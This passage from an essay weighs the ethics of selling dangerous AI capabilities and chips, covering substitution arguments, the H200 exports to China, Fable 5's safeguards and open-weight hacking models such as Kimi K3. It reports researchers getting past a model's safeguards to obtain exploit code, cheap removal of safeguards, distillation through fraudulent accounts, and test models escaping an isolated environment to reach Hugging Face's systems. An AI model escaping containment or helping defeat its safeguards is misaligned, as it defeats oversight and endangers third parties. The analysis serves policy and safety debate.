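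A slightly weaker substitute can be much less harmful or just as harmful, depending on the target. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into the Zero Energy network, so it would not be a substitute for GPT-6 Astra against a target like that. But if the neighbour's grid still uses default passwords, both models could probably get in. A general benchmark isn't enough, so the supplier has to compare the models on the likely target.

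The formula also assumes that the buyer will buy only one of the two products. This is reasonable for flaw-finding models, because a ministry that has one good model gains less from a second. It is a poor assumption for chips, because a buyer that wants as much computing power as possible will buy from both sellers. The rival's offer is then irrelevant, and nearly all of the harm the sale enables would not have happened without it.

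Refusing to sell may lower the chance that a rival makes the sale. If a leading company refuses and explains why, the rival's government may look more closely at its own exporter. The person estimating that chance often earns a commission on the sale. A sales director who puts it at 80 per cent when it is 50 has understated the added harm by 12 units, and nobody will be able to prove the mistake once the sale goes through.

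### The insult to the victims

Christensen argues that the sale could harm people even if the sales director is right that the rival would deliver an identical model tomorrow. He addresses this argument to consequentialists, who are the most likely to accept the inconsequence argument because they judge acts by their results.

In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen distinguishes a conditional exporter, who sells to an oppressive or aggressive state only when the sale is unlikely to make a difference, from an unconditional one, who sells regardless. The unconditional exporter plainly gives the victims' interests too little weight. The conditional exporter may not, but the victims can't see anyone's reasons, only that a foreign company is supplying the people who abuse them. Christensen compares them to a job applicant who loses to a better candidate but reasonably infers from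 the employer's behaviour that the reason was race, and so has been insulted whether or not the employer meant it.

Christensen calls this an expressed harm. It exists only if the victims experience it, so a consequentialist can count it along with their other suffering. He also points out that a government buys a given batch of weapons from one seller but can receive offers from many. Each offer adds an insult, even if only one leads to a sale. For example, Britain invites governments such as Bahrain's and Saudi Arabia's to a large arms fair in London every two years, and an American offer to Bahrain doesn't cancel the British invitation.

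A consequentialist can accept all this and still approve many sales. People in the neighbouring country would surely mind a blackout far more than an insult, and even a modest benefit from the sale could outweigh the insult. Christensen grants that expressed harm isn't decisive. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the sale does no good that wouldn't happen anyway. That may be false if the ministry really repairs its grid.

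The supplier could also avoid the insult by selling secretly. Christensen answers that the arms trade needs openness for other reasons, such as exposing corruption and enforcing the rules. That is a good reason to reject secrecy, but the argument then depends mostly on harms other than the insult. He suggests that the exporter could remove the insult by sharing its profits with the victims. Britain, for example, could have given part of its tear gas revenue to Hong Kong's democracy movement, though he doubts that any government would do this.

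For AI, the size of the insult probably depends on how the supplier sells. A dissident has little reason to feel singled out by a chatbot available in a hundred countries, including their own. A company shows its priorities much more clearly when it sends engineers to adapt the flaw-finding model for the security police.

Some philosophers object to the sale even if nobody feels insulted. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results, often discuss Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who meets a soldier about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldier will spare the other nineteen if Jim shoots one, and many deontologists think Jim may do it. Victor Tadros changes the story so that the soldier means to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. It seems clearly wrong for Jim to shoot, even though the villager will die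 either way.

Christensen notes that most arms exporters, unlike Jim, don't intend the killing, but he thinks they may still be exploiting the victims' bad situation. Unlike a funeral director, who earns money from a death by helping the mourners, the exporter earns it by helping the abuser.

The consequentialist will reply that the villager still dies if Jim walks away, and that Jim's refusal does nothing for the villager's family. This is a moral disagreement, so better evidence about rival suppliers can't settle it. The exploitation objection does at least distinguish between sales that the inconsequence argument treats alike. A supplier that secures a hospital's computers for an aggressive government is paid for protecting patients, while one that sells the same government the weights, expecting an attack, profits at the expense of the people who will lose electricity.

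### When every seller has the same excuse

The rival company's sales director can make the same argument. Suppose both companies are ready to supply the ministry. By the formula, neither company's sale adds any harm, because the other would have immediately supplied the model instead. Yet if both refused, the neighbouring country would be spared all 50 units of harm. If the argument excuses one company, it excuses both, and then neither has done anything wrong by supplying the model, even though the ministry could not have got it from anyone else.

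The same difficulty led Kutz to reject the difference each person made as the measure of responsibility for the bombing of Dresden. One response is that the companies are jointly responsible for a harm they could have prevented together. A consequentialist may find this unhelpful, because the sales director controls only one company, and refusing alone saves nobody if the rival is certain to sell.

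But instead of selling or quietly refusing, the company could tell the rival's government, or its own, that it will refuse if the rival does. If that had even a 10 per cent chance of stopping both sales, it would prevent 5 units of harm on average, and would require only a few meetings and perhaps giving up a fee. A company that has never tried this can't claim that nothing it could do would make a difference, because it has compared selling only with the least effective way of not selling.

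An agreement among suppliers not to sell should be easier to reach for top AI models than for rifles, because almost all the suppliers are in two countries. But those countries are rivals, and each suspects the other of wanting the market, which makes agreement harder. Competition law may stop companies from agreeing not to serve a customer, so governments would probably have to make the agreement. Until they do, the argument that someone else will sell will sometimes be right about a single sale. Its regular use will still make an agreement less likely, because a supplier known to sell whenever someone else would gives every other supplier the same excuse.

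### When the other seller is worse

The sales director has a better argument if the rival would do more harm. For example, the company might offer only hosted access, which it can monitor, while the rival would send the weights and ask no questions. Philosophers call this the problem of worse actors. In the early 2000s campaigners pressed Talisman, a Canadian oil company, to leave Sudan, where oil revenue was helping the government pay for a civil war. Talisman sold its stake to an Indian state company that the campaigners had much less hope of influencing, and the government kept receiving oil revenue.

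In the formula's example, selling reduces expected harm only if the substitute would enable more than about 15.6 units of harm a year, compared with 10 for the company's product. The substitute has to be that much more harmful because the rival might never deliver it, and would deliver it late if it did. The case for selling improves if the company makes its own product safer. If monitored access would enable only 4 units a year, supplying it for five years would lead to 20 units of harm, less than the 32 expected from refusing.

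That calculation depends on the ministry using the safer product instead of the dangerous one. An honest ministry might well do so, since hosted access would save it the cost of a data centre. But a ministry planning an attack could use hosted access to secure its own grid and also buy the rival's weights to attack its neighbour's grid. The worse-actor argument is therefore most reliable for buyers who need the least monitoring.

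If selling would lead to less expected harm than leaving the sale to a rival, a strict consequentialist would say that the company should sell. That is hard to accept when the act itself is terrible and the difference in harm is small. If the ministry asked for help in planning the blackout, and the rival's plan would leave the hospitals without power for ten minutes longer, few people would think that the company had a duty to help. A consequentialist can answer that helping would also make the next such request easier to grant, which is true but seems to miss what is wrong with helping. But if the difference were very large, for example because the rival's carelessness would let every criminal gang get the weights, a company that refused to consider this would care more about its own record than about the victims.

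A position between the two seems right. A much worse rival can make an objectionable sale permissible, but the company doesn't have to take part in something as grave as an attack on hospitals. Some philosophers who accept this justification think the company should also say publicly that it would prefer nobody to sell, support rules that would bind its rivals too, and help compensate people who are harmed. Outsiders can use these duties to judge whether the company is sincere, because a supplier that cites a worse rival for every sale, and lobbies against the rule that would stop them both, probably just wants the business.

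### Nvidia's H200 chips

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the American company Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China (Fortune, 2025). The H200 is a powerful chip for training and running AI models, though it was not Nvidia's best. According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), a person familiar with the deliberations said that Trump saw a lower security risk because Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. This is the factual part of the inconsequence argument, the claim that the buyer can already get a substitute elsewhere.

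Chris McGuire, one of three critics who responded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, wrote that the H200 was better than any chip Huawei planned to make for at least two years, and that Huawei could produce only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia could. Both sides may have been right about performance, because a system can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, but this makes a shortage of chips worse. If Chinese companies would buy everything Huawei could make and still want more, the H200s would add to Huawei's chips instead of replacing them. McGuire estimated that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026.

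The government's January 2026 rule allowed fewer than that. It capped exports to China at half of sales to American customers, a limit that the think tank IAPS estimated at about 890,000 chips in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. IAPS still expected the sales to give a serious boost to China's most advanced AI.

How much of that boost would count as harm is a separate question. Another critic, Michael Horowitz, pointed to research showing that China's military was seeking Nvidia chips, but Chinese companies also use them for shopping and translation. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that partly defended the decision, stressed that the H200 belonged to a generation of chips Nvidia first released in 2022, so China would get good American chips but not the best. This is a reason to think each chip would do less harm, but it doesn't show that China could have got equivalent chips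 elsewhere.

Supporters also hoped to keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that officials feared a complete ban would help Huawei develop its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that sales make China rely on American technology while bans force its companies to innovate, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

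This hope fits badly with the comparison to Huawei. If Huawei's systems are as good, Chinese customers can leave Nvidia. They would depend on Nvidia only if it sold them something that Huawei can't, and then the sale would make a difference. A supporter could reply that China would have about the same computing power either way, and that only the revenue would move from Huawei to Nvidia. This is consistent but requires each H200 to displace an equal amount of Huawei's computing power, which is unlikely while Huawei can't make enough chips. The third critic, Zongyuan Zoe Liu, doubted that the dependence would last, because Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it and then build its own.

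The United States was also to receive 25 per cent of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In July 2025 he had allowed sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in return for a 15 per cent share, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. The fee doesn't make the chips less dangerous. Christensen suggested that an exporter share its profits with the victims, but here the money goes to the government that approves the sale.

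The U.S. government must judge whether a sale is safe, and it now earns more if it approves the sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Such pressure makes officials more likely to approve sales without properly consulting the evidence, though fast approval can still be careful.

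In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after China had begun granting import licences case by case. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

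AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Beijing had been restricting imports to depend less on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Huang, who returned as chief executive later that month, still defends selling to China within limits, but he has little support on the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that on December 3 the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut", and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profit before national security.

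The market figures partly support both sides. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had passed half of their home market by July 2026, but that Nvidia's still dominated the training of the most advanced models. *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) gives the two companies' shares for the first half of the year. Huawei's chips therefore seem to be a real substitute for Nvidia's in many uses, but a poor one for training the most advanced models, the use that worries the critics most.

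Beijing's import limits also weaken the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, since the Chinese government turned away chips that its own companies wanted. Huang could answer that Beijing learned to do this from years of American controls. He may be right, but then it was already too late by December 2025 to keep China dependent.

The sales may have mattered less than the critics feared, because Beijing kept most of the chips out. That wouldn't justify the decision, just as the unexpected second seller doesn't justify what Christensen's reckless exporter did. When American officials approved the sales, they didn't know that China would refuse most of the chips, but they could already read Huawei's published plans.

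### Weaker models and Fable 5

Anthropic had better evidence for a similar claim in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of its model Fable 5 and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led to the US order that restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company gave them the same work. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from them. In the formula's terms, the substitute was certain and immediate, so access to Fable 5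 added no harm of this kind.

This is a stronger case than the one for the H200 because Anthropic tested the substitutes, while the White House mostly had to predict how Huawei's systems would compare. Companies that host models can also take on new customers much faster than a chipmaker can build factories.

But the test covers only what the Amazon researchers got the model to do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have an ability that no rival could supply. When Anthropic published its findings on June 30, it said nobody had yet done this. The comparison therefore supports giving foreigners access to Fable 5 as long as its safeguards hold, but it does not support selling the weights to a foreign ministry,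 which could remove the safeguards and have the equivalent of Mythos 5.

A weaker model can also reproduce a stronger model's result without being as capable. A flaw is easier to find once somebody knows roughly where it is, and Anthropic doesn't explain how much it told the weaker models or give their success rates. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is a poor substitute for one that finds it nearly every time, at least for an attacker with little money. Anthropic also wanted the order lifted, so a repetition of the test by an outside laboratory would be stronger evidence than the company's own.

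The company has since proposed a similar comparison as a general standard. Developers would judge how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards partly by how much more the user can then do than with widely available tools. The sales director's company could apply the same standard by having the rival's model tested on a copy of the control equipment before accepting that it is "nearly as good".

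If developers apply the standard to every release, however, each new model becomes one of the available tools against which they measure the next. Over ten releases that each add very little to what an attacker can already do, models could go from struggling to attack an office network to being able to shut down a power grid. A supplier could guard against this by also comparing its model with the tools available two years earlier, or with the attacks an ordinary electricity company can withstand today.

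## How a capability spreads beyond the first buyer

Suppose the company sends the energy ministry the model's weights, and the ministry uses them only to repair its grid and report the flaws it finds. The model could still reach people whom the company would never have supplied, because the ministry now holds a file that many others want and that anyone with access can copy. A supplier that examines only its first buyer may therefore miss most of the danger.

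### How the model gets out

The ministry could pass the model on deliberately, as a favour to an ally's intelligence service or to recover some of the cost of its data centre. Illegal resellers already trade in hosted access, but the developer can close the accounts they sell. Weights are much harder to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The committees were worried about Chinese models inside American products, but a buyer could disguise an American model in the same way.

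Somebody could also take the file without the ministry's consent. In some of the best-known leaks, the supplier had given the weights to people it trusted. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model made by the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither model was dangerous by the standards of 2026. But the Mistral case should worry the ministry's supplier, because it took only one employee, and the customer may have had good intentions.

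Chips spread more slowly than model files, though smugglers have moved a lot of them. On December 8, 2025, the day President Trump approved H200 sales to China, the US Justice Department announced that a smuggling network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million in H100 and H200 chips. A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty. A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he now believed that smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. Somebody who steals the flaw-finding model needs chips to run it, so chip controls limit the damage from a leaked file, and smuggling makes those controls less effective.

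An outsider may be able to copy a model without obtaining its weights, by sending it a very large number of requests and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to distill American models. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that limits on publishing weights are futile, partly because an adversary can copy a model through ordinary access to it.

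A distilled copy may be worse than the original and arrive later, so controls on the original are not necessarily futile. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why a leading Chinese model did poorly on the hardest hacking tasks. The host of the original can also look for suspicious patterns of requests and close the accounts. Still, distillation leaks some of the capability through hosted access, so keeping the weights in-house is less secure than a supplier might assume.

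People also take ideas with them when they leave. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. Prosecutors could show which files Ding had copied, but it is much harder to stop engineers from using what they remember about which experiments failed. Scher adds that researchers can test many new ideas on a cluster of chips so small that no known method could reliably find it. AI systems may also come to do most AI research, in which case much of the know-how that now takes years to teach would be stored in a file.

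Even if nobody resells, steals or copies anything, building a model with the same capability gets cheaper as methods and chips improve. This happens even though, as Woodward and Rogoyski write, the most advanced models become two to three and a half times as expensive to develop every year. If the cost of reaching a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that cost $300 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million in five years, which a criminal gang might be able to afford.

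Running a model of a given ability has become cheaper too. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the prices of running several models on a long simulated attack. One attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released less than seven months later that got about as far. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost only $1.19 per attempt but didn't get as far. These figures come from advertised prices, so an attacker's real costs could differ.

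### What each extra holder adds

Suppose that each holder of the model has a one per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. Suppose also that the holders are independent, meaning that what one of them does has no effect on the odds for the others. One holder gets through the year without a disaster with probability 0.99. For ten holders, the probability that all of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.90. That leaves roughly a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them causes a disaster. For n holders, each with a yearly chance p, the chance of at least one disaster is:

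1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one disaster if p is 1% | Chance if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | about 10% | about 1% |
| 100 | about 63% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 63% |

Extra years have the same effect as extra holders, so ten holders over ten years also produce a 63 per cent chance. The one per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for any model. The table still shows that an official who approves a hundred licences, each with a one per cent risk, can create an unreasonable overall risk even though each approval looks reasonable.

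A country that can't reduce the number of people who have a model can still lower p by improving its defences. The right-hand column shows that cutting each holder's chance to a tenth offsets a tenfold increase in holders. There is some evidence that defenders can do this. Martin reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by November 2026, and each fix that customers install removes an opportunity for all holders at once.

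The formula is less reliable when the holders aren't independent. A hundred people running the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so one repair could stop them all, but without it they could all succeed. Linked risks like these lead to fewer bad years than the formula predicts, but the bad years are far worse. In the extreme case where the holders always succeed or fail together, the chance of any disaster in a given year is only one per cent, but such a year would bring a hundred of them. The average number of disasters, n × p, is one a year either way.

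Holders also differ in how dangerous they are. If ten careful governments each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and one criminal gang has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 21 per cent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the gang. The company chose the ministry as a buyer, but it has no say in who the eleventh holder is. As a capability spreads, the number of holders grows and the average holder usually becomes more dangerous.

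On these figures, each new holder adds the same amount to the expected number of disasters, however many others already have the capability. Later holders add less to the chance of at least one disaster. The first adds one percentage point, while one who joins a hundred others adds less than 0.4 of a point. That addition is smaller only because a disaster was already likely, and the victims of a second blackout are harmed no less because there was an earlier one. A supplier would therefore be wrong to conclude that a late sale hardly matters.

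### The most optimistic supplier decides

The formula also applies to mistakes by suppliers. Suppose five companies could each supply the flaw-finding model to a particular buyer, and that doing so would cause more harm than good. All five mean well and study the evidence, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the transfer is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten companies, it is about 65 per cent.

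The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

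The most optimistic supplier decides for the whole group and is also the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits, which can lead to a mistake even though nobody in the example is greedy. A supplier that knows four others are considering the same transfer should therefore ask for stronger evidence than it would if it were alone. To keep the group's chance of a mistake at 10 per cent, each of the five would have to reduce its own to about 2 per cent.

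Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the group would decide, for instance by sharing their evidence or by acting only if most of the others would. One objection is that the lone dissenter is sometimes right. The academics who published strong encryption methods over the American government's objections made it possible for ordinary people to bank and shop safely online. But encryption mostly protects people, and a supplier of the flaw-finding model can't assume that its dissent will turn out as well. Sharing opinions also helps less if all five companies relied on the same faulty test, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

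In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading suppliers, said they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They said they were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause such research, but the statement announced no pause. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

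The companies are withholding findings, which may be even easier to copy than a model because using them may not require a data centre. Withholding them protects people only until someone else makes the same discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her position seems compatible with a temporary restriction. If others will eventually find the weaknesses, the companies should use the time to help people replace the vulnerable systems, which they can do without publishing instructions for an attack.

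### Publishing the weights: Kimi K3

When a developer publishes a model's weights, n in the formula becomes the number of people who can get the file and enough computing power, including those who would fail any identity or background check. A single optimistic developer can make this decision for everyone else.

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. They published the results on July 23, before the weights came out, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

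The testers gave the model two tests. ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks developed at Carnegie Mellon University, starts with a known flaw in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it reaches. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the testers think would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American average in the first row of the table comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

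| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models but solved none of the company's harder challenges.

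UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the public couldn't have got the same results from the released versions. Kimi K3's overall rating is less certain than the other models' because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had a planted route for an attacker, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if somebody gave it a way in and told it to attack.

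Moonshot published the weights as promised. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the licence imposes commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to the model. A licence like this can restrain a business that fears being sued, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who is already breaking more serious laws.

### The next version caught up

Moonshot released a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. The American government had tried in June to keep Mythos 5 and one other model from foreigners.

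*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2. That network had basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. On a harder version, where the model had to start from outside the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21 of 23. A successful Kimi run cost about $42. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, which OpenAI's two Astra models had beaten.

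The tests included too few attempts to rule out modest differences between the two models. The networks again had no defenders, and the first two had attack routes planted in them. The testers ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and Kimi didn't refuse any requests.

Moonshot had tried to make the model less dangerous before publishing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's unusually frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. This doesn't contradict the British results, because AISI didn't test exploit writing. Moonshot may have weakened that skill but left the model good at the rest of an attack, such as moving from one machine to the next. People who have the weights can also try to train that skill back in.

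AISI's July analysis estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The estimates use different tests, so they don't show clearly whether the gap is shrinking. On any of them, a hacking ability that only a few American companies control today will probably be available to anybody with enough chips in well under a year.

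Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. If that happens, anyone could download a model that can break into Zero Energy, whatever the company decides about the ministry. Buyers who can wait are therefore more likely to find a substitute, and the ministry's neighbours have a rough deadline for their repairs.

### What attackers have done with open models

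Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave an early account of the effects in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 24, 2026). It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin quotes it. The frameworks let a model search for weaknesses, learn from its failures and keep going with little human attention. One was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same framework.

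A similar attack hit South Korea in late September and early October, when somebody breached several of the country's largest banks within days. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The committee wants the United States to rely less on Chinese AI, so it had a reason to choose a striking example, but the attack fits what the British agency described.

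The British warning is less alarming about what each attacker can do. Attackers still relied on familiar weaknesses, and the agency said their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools are also fairly easy for defenders to detect, at least until somebody builds a stealthier one. The agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

In terms of the formula, open models had so far increased the number of capable attackers much more than each attacker's chance of causing a disaster. But the warning came only weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so it probably provides little evidence about models at that level.

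### For and against openness

Many honest users have good reasons to want the weights. They can run the model on their own computers without sending private data to anyone, adapt it to their work and pay only for the computing power. AISI also points out that outside researchers need weights for some safety research, including some of AISI's own.

An open model also can't be switched off. After Anthropic disabled two of its models in June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski recommended that smaller countries use open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to American ones. This could be the energy ministry's best reason to use an open model. A model six months out of date can still find many faults in an old power grid, and the ministry wouldn't have to show its plans to a foreign company or depend on that company's government.

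Open models can also help defenders during an attack. In July 2026, several OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards escaped an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the intrusion. When defenders run their own model, a supplier's filters can't mistake them for attackers and block their requests.

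The case for limits starts from the fact that publication can't be undone and the safeguards on published copies are weak. According to the congressional report, someone could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

Published models may carry dangers besides hacking skill. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the personal data used to train commercial models could help foreign armies with surveillance and targeting. They propose keeping such data out of the models, whether or not the weights are public. That approach would not help with hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write good software as to break it.

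Limits on release mostly just delay the spread of a capability, as defenders of openness often point out, but delay is valuable if people use it. Suppose a developer waits six months before publishing a model, and in that time gives electricity companies and software makers access so that they can repair the weaknesses the model finds. When the developer then publishes the same file, it can do less harm. If nobody repairs anything in the meantime, waiting achieves very little. Delay takes away fairly little of the benefit of openness, since a researcher or a hospital can usually manage with last year's model.

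Most models add little to what attackers can already do, and developers should be free to publish them. A developer should hold back a model that can break into well-secured networks until the defenders of hospitals, banks and power grids have had a real chance to prepare. This is hardest to do for power companies and others that are slow to repair their systems, because they may need years and no developer is likely to wait that long while its competitors publish.

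Governments can do little about a model's weights once they are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because even a free model needs hardware to run on. American rules on publication wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models, so countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models as a hedge could lose access to new ones.

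### How much later spread counts against the first sale

The best-known case of a dangerous technology spreading from buyer to buyer is that of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that uses centrifuges to enrich uranium. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts. European firms then sold Pakistan many of the components it needed for its nuclear weapons programme. From the late 1980s, Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television a few months later.

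A European firm that sold parts to Pakistan in the 1970s could say that Khan and his colleagues freely chose to sell to Libya. Their choice reduces the firm's share of the blame for Libya's programme, but as Pattison argued about arming rebels, a supplier still has to consider what it can foresee other people doing. The firm has a better excuse if it couldn't have foreseen such a trade, which had few precedents. A supplier in 2026 can't use that excuse, because Khan's career is now a precedent. Specific warnings matter even more than precedents. The former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers said in 2005 that the Netherlands had twice let Khan go because the CIA wanted to keep watching him. If that is right, both governments risked the safety of everyone his later customers might threaten.

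How much harm a supplier should consider before a sale is a separate question from how much blame it deserves afterwards. Before selling, the company should count all the harm it expects from later holders, because a person who loses power in a blackout is harmed just as much if the model changed hands three times first. It may leave out only the harm those holders would have done anyway with models from other sources. Afterwards, a company that investigated the buyer's security thoroughly and was unlucky deserves much less blame than one that never asked where the buyer would keep the model.

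When an honest buyer has poor security, its locks and staff may matter more than its intentions, because a leak could give the model to many others. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the weights leak from the ministry soon after they arrive, and that a hundred others would then have them. If every holder, including the ministry, is equally likely to cause a disaster, the company should expect ten times as many disasters from the later holders as from the ministry (0.1 × 100). This ratio is the same however dangerous the model is. The two risks would be equal only if the ministry cut the chance of a leak to one per cent.

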